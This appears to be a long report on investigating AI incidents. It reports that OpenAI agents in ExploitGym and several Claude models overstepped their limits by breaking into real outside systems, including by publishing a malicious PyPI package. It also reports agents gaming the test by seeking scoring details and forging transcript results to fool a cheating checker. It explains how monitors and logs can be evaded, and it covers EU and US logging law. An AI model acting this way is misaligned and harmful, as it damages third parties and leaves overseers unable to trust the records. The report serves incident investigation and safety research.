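On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. Staff began shutting down ExploitGym and preserved the contents of an outside storage account that the agents had been using. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same breach, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

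Matching credentials alone would not have proved the connection, because two unrelated intruders can hold the same stolen credential. But Hugging Face had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. All three are very unlikely to match by coincidence.

The companies might have made the match on 17 July if Hugging Face had shared the hostname and the account name when OpenAI first contacted it. Hugging Face's public notice gave neither. Publishing such details can reveal to an attacker what investigators know, but sharing them privately avoids most of that risk. An earlier match might also have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests.

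### What METR and Redwood Research examined

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI-safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That kind of search can miss agents whose involvement nobody expected. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched for any agent that had accessed the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

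The wider set revealed at least one mistake. METR had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of a project, but it was part of the names of two agents. One had started the board, and the other had handed out hundreds of assignments.

To check how complete the new set of transcripts was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. It concluded that agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, although a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, so METR estimated that it could see a little over 90% of the activity. The agents had also communicated in places that the copy of the board did not cover.

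The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. It still could not explain why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process ended their runs. An audit log of the system that starts and stops the tests could show whether this happened.

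Reading 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each would take one person about 32 years of full-time work, and many were longer. METR therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the material. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR's agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that its agents had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed.

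The written reasoning changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face had inferred from commands and logs that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

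### False entries in the transcripts

The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so many of them looked for ways to falsify them. METR found clear evidence that they succeeded in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. In one test, the transcript shows the result "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL".

Every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR probably undercounted, because its automated search missed at least one case METR knew about, and a more careful forgery would be harder to find.

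OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two claims can both be true if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after the system had written it. OpenAI does not say whether it means this or that those logs contain no false results, in which case the claims conflict. Redwood Research helpfully distinguishes the log files the agents could reach from the separate source of the transcripts.

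| What agents tried to change | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Log files on the agent's own machine | Agents changed some, with no effect on the transcripts |
| Earlier entries in the transcript itself | METR found no successful change up to 13 July |
| New results on their way into the transcript | False results in at least 96 transcripts |

A log can therefore be safe from editing and still contain false information. Suppose the heater company's ticket agent has taken control of the machine that runs its commands. The agent deletes 4,000 tickets, but the machine reports that it deleted 12. A well-protected central log would store 12. The company would discover the false count only by comparing the log with a record from the database server, which the agent could not control.

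The system that records an agent's commands should run outside the agent's sandbox, under credentials the agent cannot obtain, and investigators should have a second record from whatever system the agent acted on. In October METR argued that companies should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, and OpenAI's timeline supports this. On 19 July agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's own security-monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to change any records.

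METR could not completely rule out changes to the message board either. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had done so.

### Containing the incident and keeping the evidence

About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down its work with that family of models and restricted access to the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the model. When METR arrived four days later, it could not run the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

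The lockdown left open whether impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat, a central question about the incident's cause. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that impossible tasks were a cause. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. An agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early, so longer working time could also explain the pattern.

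METR could have tried to separate the two explanations by resampling if it had had access to the model. It could have restarted agents from just before they found the board, given half of them a solvable task, and kept the time limit the same for all. If far fewer of that half had joined, the impossible tasks would be the more likely cause. The transcripts can show only that the two things occurred together.

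OpenAI ran experiments after the incident and reports that the instructions and software from its Codex product can reduce how often a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the original rate. It does not name the model it tested, and METR had no chance to repeat the experiment on the model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI had good reasons to lock the model down. Nobody yet knew everything its agents had done, and another careless run could have started a second attack. But OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so it could restore access by letting investigators run the model on machines with no outside connection, using imitations of Artifactory and Hugging Face. Building these would take time, and the model might behave differently if it detected the imitation.

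Wiping a machine, like replacing a faulty pod, destroys any evidence that nobody has copied first. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face wiped and reinstalled their affected machines. OpenAI made a copy before removing files from the outside storage account, and that copy contained the credentials that connected the two investigations.

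### Who set the limits of the investigation

METR had no legal power to demand records. It agreed with OpenAI on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR had included all three in its general proposal for such investigations. The agreement also excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's systems and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

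OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private version had more than 100. It also removed details of how the main model was trained and used, which it considered commercially sensitive.

Critics argue that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated chooses the dates and can delete text, especially when the investigators need its goodwill to be invited back. They also object that METR saw almost nothing from the weeks when the agents first learned to cooperate, so it could not explain how the behaviour began.

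METR concedes part of this. It says it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. But it stands by its conclusions and says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but an investigator willing to hide a serious redaction would have had little reason to admit that the relationship had influenced the report at all.

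OpenAI also gave METR more access than it had first agreed to, including two extra visits and about 1,000 more transcripts. This makes it less likely that OpenAI tried to hide the agents' conduct during those days. The objection about scope remains, because nearly all the additional data came from the same week in July.

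## Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluation incidents

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test meant to be sealed off. It found four incidents in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems. Anthropic had kept the transcripts and could still run the models, whereas OpenAI had locked away the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Anthropic could therefore test explanations by experiment, and within six weeks it had withdrawn its first account of the cause.

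### Four incidents in seven runs

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests, where a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to enter a security company's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into a third party's system after its own target shut down. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target, tried to give up the task, and then did much the same.

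According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first two organisations the company reached had not noticed anything. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of its own involvement only by reading its transcripts.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

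### Keeping transcripts and finding them

Anthropic started its search on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, but the agents missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January.

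Anthropic had therefore held a record of the January break-in for about seven months without knowing what was in it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished. A 90-day retention period would have destroyed the January record by early May.

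After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring, but finding four known cases is only a small test of the scan. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Investigators could measure a scan's accuracy better by planting a few hundred artificial break-ins, worded in different ways, among the transcripts and counting how many it flagged.

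A better index, listing every outside address that each run's machines contacted, would also have helped, because a simple database query could then have found the missing set. The agents had to infer from a transcript whether a run had reached the internet, whereas a network log records connections directly. The query would have worked even though the environment's settings were wrong, because the log would show what the machines did. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

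### How the diagnosis changed

The right fix for an incident depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to speed up a program, a simple filter that asks for permission before any deletion may be enough, but a model that was deliberately escaping oversight would find a way round it.

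On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It said the models had been told they had no internet access and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. By that explanation, the main fix was to seal the test environment properly. By 31 August the company also blamed the models' reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

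In its full assessment of 9 September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. It said the models had acted recklessly and had reasoned in a biased way, reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said that in July it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

At action 81 of 1,881 in the transcript, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. That conclusion could have been an honest mistake or an excuse.

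A model's reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In the internal research model's run, however, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the research model had not written about the harm it had caused. An investigator therefore needs the reasoning, but should also have someone review the actions without it.

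### What Mythos 5 recognised out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet at all by showing each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

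The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore the question. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model some reason to doubt what it saw.

In a further experiment, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, at about action 70, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at about action 1,400. The prompt's statement was there from the start, so it can't by itself explain why the model became less willing to acknowledge possible harm as evidence of a real network accumulated.

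Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%. Because the answers contradict each other, any one of them is weak evidence of what the model believed, like the Replit agent's confession.

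### Editing the evidence and restarting the model

In each resampling test, Anthropic changed one thing in a transcript, restarted the model from there, and counted how often it still took the harmful action. This gave Anthropic evidence that did not depend on the models' explanations. The table shows the main results.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Added signs of a real network, such as genuine certificate details | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but still acted outside the test in about 45%, as before |
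| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route; in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder to stay within the task's scope | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, and in 40% if three turns followed it |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record of a long-established business | It acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
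| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | It acted in 23% of runs, almost always only reading data |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It stopped in none of the runs, compared with 5.5% before |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to end the task without penalty | It gave up in every run within four turns of losing its target |

The results fit a model that carries on as long as the evidence leaves some room for doubt. The first two rows are hard to reconcile with either of the simpler accounts of Mythos 5. If it had sincerely believed in the simulation and cared about real harm, strong signs of a real network should have made it more cautious. The explicit statement should have made no difference to a model that knew the network was real and did not care.

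The reminder experiment suggests one reason. After three turns of its own work, Mythos 5 was less likely to follow an instruction that it would otherwise usually have obeyed. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal model.

Opus 4.7 described the target as a real company in its reasoning, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. The model's behaviour changed when Anthropic added evidence that it had no permission, but not when it was given more evidence that the company was real. A developer who treated all four incidents as cases of mistaking reality for a simulation would have chosen the wrong fix for this model.

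Resampling also undermined the most encouraging part of the July report. The internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped by itself, which Anthropic had cited as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if it had kept following the same reasoning for continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. A transcript records one outcome of a partly random process, so an investigator can't tell from the transcript alone whether that outcome was typical.

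The last row of the table suggests that giving models a working way to abandon a task might help, with less work than retraining. The internal model willingly abandoned its task when it had an accepted way to do so. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort as soon as its target became unreachable, and seven more times later, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working.

### Reading the model's internal state

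Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. As a model reads and writes, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. Anthropic's main tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary text.

Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that something was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the description said that a real page had loaded. A second tool compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. It found signs of words like "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences about the simulation than in comparison text (11.6% of positions against 8.2%), although the sentences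 about the simulation contained no such hedges.

These results are suggestive at best. The autoencoder's descriptions can include false details, and it is hard to judge whether 19% is high without knowing how often the same description would appear for a model that really was in a simulation. Some of the descriptions also have an innocent explanation. For example, certain answers were described as "building a justification for continuing", which a model does whenever it argues that its surroundings are simulated, whether or not it is sincere. Anthropic treats the findings as weak support for its other experiments and would not rely on them alone.

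In future cases, an investigator could use tools like these only with access to the weights. If the company kept the transcript and the exact model version, the investigator could recompute the activations, so the company doesn't need to store them at the time.

### What the experiments leave open

Investigators could not safely give Mythos 5 access to the real PyPI again, so when Anthropic let a restarted model continue for several turns, another Claude model simulated the results of its commands. If those results looked artificial, the restarted model might have behaved differently from the original. It also started from everything the original had done up to that point, so some of its misconduct may have continued the earlier pattern.

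Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outputs and could not check all the classifications by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, because a slightly too strict grader should affect both conditions similarly. This favours the resampling results. Yet Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising because relying on written reasoning had led Anthropic to the diagnosis it later withdrew.

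It is also unclear whether newer models would avoid these mistakes. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after concluding, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about a similar improvement in the institute's tests. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

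### The search through the training records

To find where the biased reasoning came from, Anthropic then searched its records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It found no single root cause.

Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. They did not become more common during training, which suggests that the rewards were not teaching them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. In one episode, it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. The website really was simulated, so the training may have taught the model to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

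Anthropic's lineage records pointed to a training choice as a likely contributor. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that the model could not properly complete, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable and partly because the company suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

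Anthropic could test this idea because it had kept a checkpoint from midway through training. It trained a new version from that checkpoint with a wider set of such tasks and compared it with the released model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a lower score means less biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. The experiment shows that the extra training reduces the bias in simulated tests, but not where the bias came from or why it was so severe in the PyPI incident.

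### Outside checks

Anthropic published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run so that other people could examine its analysis, but in July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations. Anyone can search the published transcript for evidence that Anthropic missed, though only people with access to Mythos 5 can repeat the resampling.

The company also corrected its September account a day after publishing it. The malicious package had been available for less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and the internal model had got into one neighbouring system rather than several. The corrections do not affect the diagnosis, but an outside investigator could check both against the records of PyPI and the affected organisations.

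Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. In July, Anthropic said the planned review would also let METR run the relevant models. These terms are broader than those METR had at OpenAI.

The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR's list of updates contained no report on the incidents as of 23 November 2026, and its home page featured none on 5 December. METR did publish a review of an Anthropic risk report in October, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's own report. For now, the revised diagnosis rests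 on Anthropic's investigation of its own models.

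## Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Anthropic could revise its diagnosis because it had chosen to keep its transcripts. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

### Which systems are high-risk

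A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as identifying people by their faces, marking exams, hiring, credit scoring, policing or border control. Article 6 exempts some systems in these fields that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I lists the relevant laws, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and gas appliances.

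Software that cuts off a heater's gas when it detects a blocked vent would therefore probably be high-risk. The heater company's support assistant probably isn't, because it runs on a website and isn't a component of the heater. It might be high-risk if the company built it into the heater's display. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A customer's lawyer could argue that advice about vents belongs in the second group.

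The company's claims classifier doesn't match any use in Annex III, so on the most natural reading, the Act would not have required the company to log the conversation of 1 March or the rejected claims. Cars are on a separate list to which the logging rules don't directly apply, so the Act itself would not have required Tesla to keep its crash snapshot. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, which may help with borderline cases.

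Hiring software is a clearer example. If the heater company buys a program that ranks job applicants, the program's developer is the provider and the heater company is the deployer.

### When the duties begin

The logging and documentation rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

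Systems already on the market get a grace period. If a developer sells the first copy of its hiring software on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Developers and regulators may well disagree about whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

Incident reporting was not postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems were postponed, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

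### What counts as an event

High-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. This wording requires the capability to record, but doesn't expressly require recording to be on when the customer receives the system. Amazon Bedrock, for example, has the capability but leaves it off by default. A developer who shipped hiring software with logging off would still have a weak case, because other articles depend on logs existing and require deployers to monitor the system.

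The system must be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. The Act doesn't define "event". According to the appliedAI Institute, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, so companies have to decide based on their risk assessment and the system's purpose.

| Evidence | Argument that Article 12 requires it | Argument that it doesn't |
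|---|---|---|
| Full input and output | Nobody can judge a ranking without the application and the score | A note that a ranking took place may be enough to record the event |
| Exact model version | Without it, a substantial modification may go unnoticed | The provider may record versions elsewhere, such as in a release history |
| Retrieved documents | The Act's definition of "input data" includes data a system acquires itself | Article 12 mentions input data only for remote biometric identification |

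Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted person's face. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The list doesn't include input that produced no match, so if the system failed to recognise someone, there may be no image to examine.

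This list weakens the argument that "events" always include the full input, because lawmakers named the input explicitly when they wanted it logged. But the list sets a minimum for one kind of system and doesn't limit what other systems must record. The argument for recording the model version is the strongest, since Article 12 expressly mentions modifications.

Even a log with all of this could omit the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that many serious failures come from how people and AI share work. If a recruiter approved 200 rankings in two minutes, a log of the software's outputs would not show that nobody had checked them.

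### What the standards would settle

Once the EU formally recognises a technical standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The EU has not yet recognised a standard for logging. The European standards body CEN put its draft, prEN 18229-1, out for formal comment in May 2026. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

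The European draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that reached its final draft stage in spring 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still describes it as a final draft, and the European edition is planned for 14 June 2027.

CEN's draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market. A log that recorded the model version only as "latest" would probably fail this test.

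The international draft has looser requirements for logging text. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), logs "can" include inputs and outputs, but companies choose which events to record based on risk. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the information the draft requires, most of which concerns errors: codes, messages, severity, failed operations and attempts to recover.

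That is a poor fit for many AI failures. Software that ranks a qualified applicant last produces no error code, and the assistant that recommended tape didn't produce one either. Under a narrow reading of the draft, a company could keep a complete log of software errors and have no record of the harmful answer.

The draft would also make companies explain how they choose which events to log, how long they keep logs and what happens when storage fills up. An investigator could use that explanation to tell whether a missing entry means nothing happened or the system had stopped recording.

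### Six months of logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both requirements apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The 2026 amendments left these articles unchanged.

Suppose the hiring software ranks a woman last on 1 March 2028, after the rules have begun, and she complains on 15 April. The company has to keep the log until about 1 September, so it should still have it when she complains. But if the log shows only that the software ranked her at 14:02, she is in much the same position as the heater company with its CloudTrail entry.

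A failure is harder to investigate when it is discovered late. Suppose an update on 1 March 2028 made the software rank women lower, and a manager notices the pattern on 1 March 2029. If the company deletes logs after six months, it has no logs from before September 2028, including any from before the update. It still has records of 3,000 people if 500 apply each month, half of them women. If the software shortlisted 20% of those men and 12% of those women, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

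The company could therefore show that a disparity existed, although it would have to check for differences in qualifications. It could not compare rankings from before and after the update, which would be the best evidence of the cause. It would also have no logs for the 3,000 people ranked during the first six months. The manager would need to suspend deletion immediately, because the company would lose another day of evidence for each day it waited.

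A company that treats six months as the standard period may be breaking the rule, because the period must also suit the system's purpose. Hiring discrimination often becomes visible only across many decisions. A rejected applicant in Germany generally has two months to assert a claim, while in France the limit is five years from when the discrimination came to light. CEN's draft would require companies to keep logs of irreversible harm until someone can identify and attribute it. If a lost job opportunity counts as irreversible harm, six months would often be too short.

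The words "under their control" can also leave a gap. If the developer hosts the hiring software, the heater company may have no logs of its own. Flux Point Studios points out in a guide that a system often outlasts the software contract, so relying on the vendor's copy is risky. The heater company could avoid relying on that copy by negotiating a right to export the logs.

### The conflict with data protection

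A complete log of a hiring system would contain applicants' work histories, and perhaps their health problems or reasons for leaving a job. The AI Act does not override the GDPR's limits on collecting and keeping such personal data.

The GDPR allows companies to process personal data when a legal obligation requires it, so they can normally keep the logs that the Act requires for six months. But Article 12 doesn't clearly require logs to include the text of an application. A company that wants to keep the text may have to rely on its legitimate interest in investigating complaints, and weigh that interest against the applicants' privacy.

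In 2021 the French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended keeping logs for six months to a year in ordinary cases, and longer with a good reason. That advice covered records of who had viewed or changed personal data, so it doesn't settle how long to keep the text of prompts. Under the ISO/IEC draft, companies may limit a log's contents or remove identifying details, and should explain these choices.

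A company could keep different records for different periods, for example storing the model version, score and an applicant number for three years and the application text for one. Investigators could then find out when a disparity began even after the text had been deleted.

The GDPR also gives an injured person two rights that can help her with evidence. She can ask a company for a copy of her data and, if she needs the data for a legal claim, ask the company to keep what it would otherwise delete. The heater company's customer could have used both rights if she lived in the EU. Like a court order, they would have covered only records that still existed.

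Discrimination by ethnic origin is also hard to detect, because companies often don't have that information and the GDPR restricts its use. The amended Act lets them process it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects applicants, but it may leave an outside investigator unable to repeat the analysis. The company should at least keep a record of its method and the totals for each group.

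### Documentation that lasts ten years

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system. The documentation includes the system's version, its design, the origin and labelling of its training data, its test results and later changes. Article 18 requires the provider to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form.

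In the discrimination case, the manager's discovery in 2029 would fall well within the ten years. The documentation should show that the developer updated the software in March 2028 and how it tested the new version. But the developer must only describe the training data and need not keep a copy. Nothing in these articles expressly requires it to keep the old model's weights either, so an investigator might know which version to test but be unable to run it.

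If the developer built its software on a rented model, the model's supplier would hold much of the relevant information. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs to comply. The developer could use that agreement to obtain a record of each model version and of changes to the servers.

### Changing a system before telling the authorities

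Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by hiring software can qualify.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act generally gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident after they or the deployer become aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can file an incomplete report first.

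After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the Act's most direct protection for evidence, but it has several weaknesses:

- It applies to investigations. A provider could argue that an urgent repair is a corrective action instead.
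- It binds the provider, so it doesn't clearly stop a deployer from restarting the servers.
- The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission.
- The routine deletion of logs may not count as altering the system.

The restriction on altering the system applies to the investigation that follows the report, and the report may come 15 days after the discovery. An update on the first day could therefore destroy evidence before the restriction applies, as it could with the heater company's pods, unless the provider first copied its logs, settings and model files. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Commission's draft guidance repeats the restriction.

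These rules don't cover an incident involving only a general-purpose model. Providers of the most capable such models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, a duty that the European Commission's draft guidance (2025) doesn't cover. A voluntary EU code of practice recommends that these providers keep information about a serious incident for at least five years.

### California, New York and Illinois

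Three US states have passed laws for companies that develop the most powerful models, but none of these laws would cover the heater company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers would not automatically have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

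SB 53 does not require developers to keep prompts, transcripts or access logs for any set period. Under its retention rule, a developer that removes information from a published safety document must keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting limit to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep detailed test records for as long as they deployed a model, plus five years. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. The amended act sets no general retention period for operational logs.

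Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. The audits give developers a reason to keep better records, but it is unclear whether the law requires them to keep any particular operational log, or for how long.

A developer in California or New York could therefore report an incident on time and still lose the transcript needed to explain it. The EU's six-month log retention rule gives more protection against that loss, but it applies to high-risk systems, and the models in the July 2026 break-in were running internal tests.

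## What auditors check, and what they are shown

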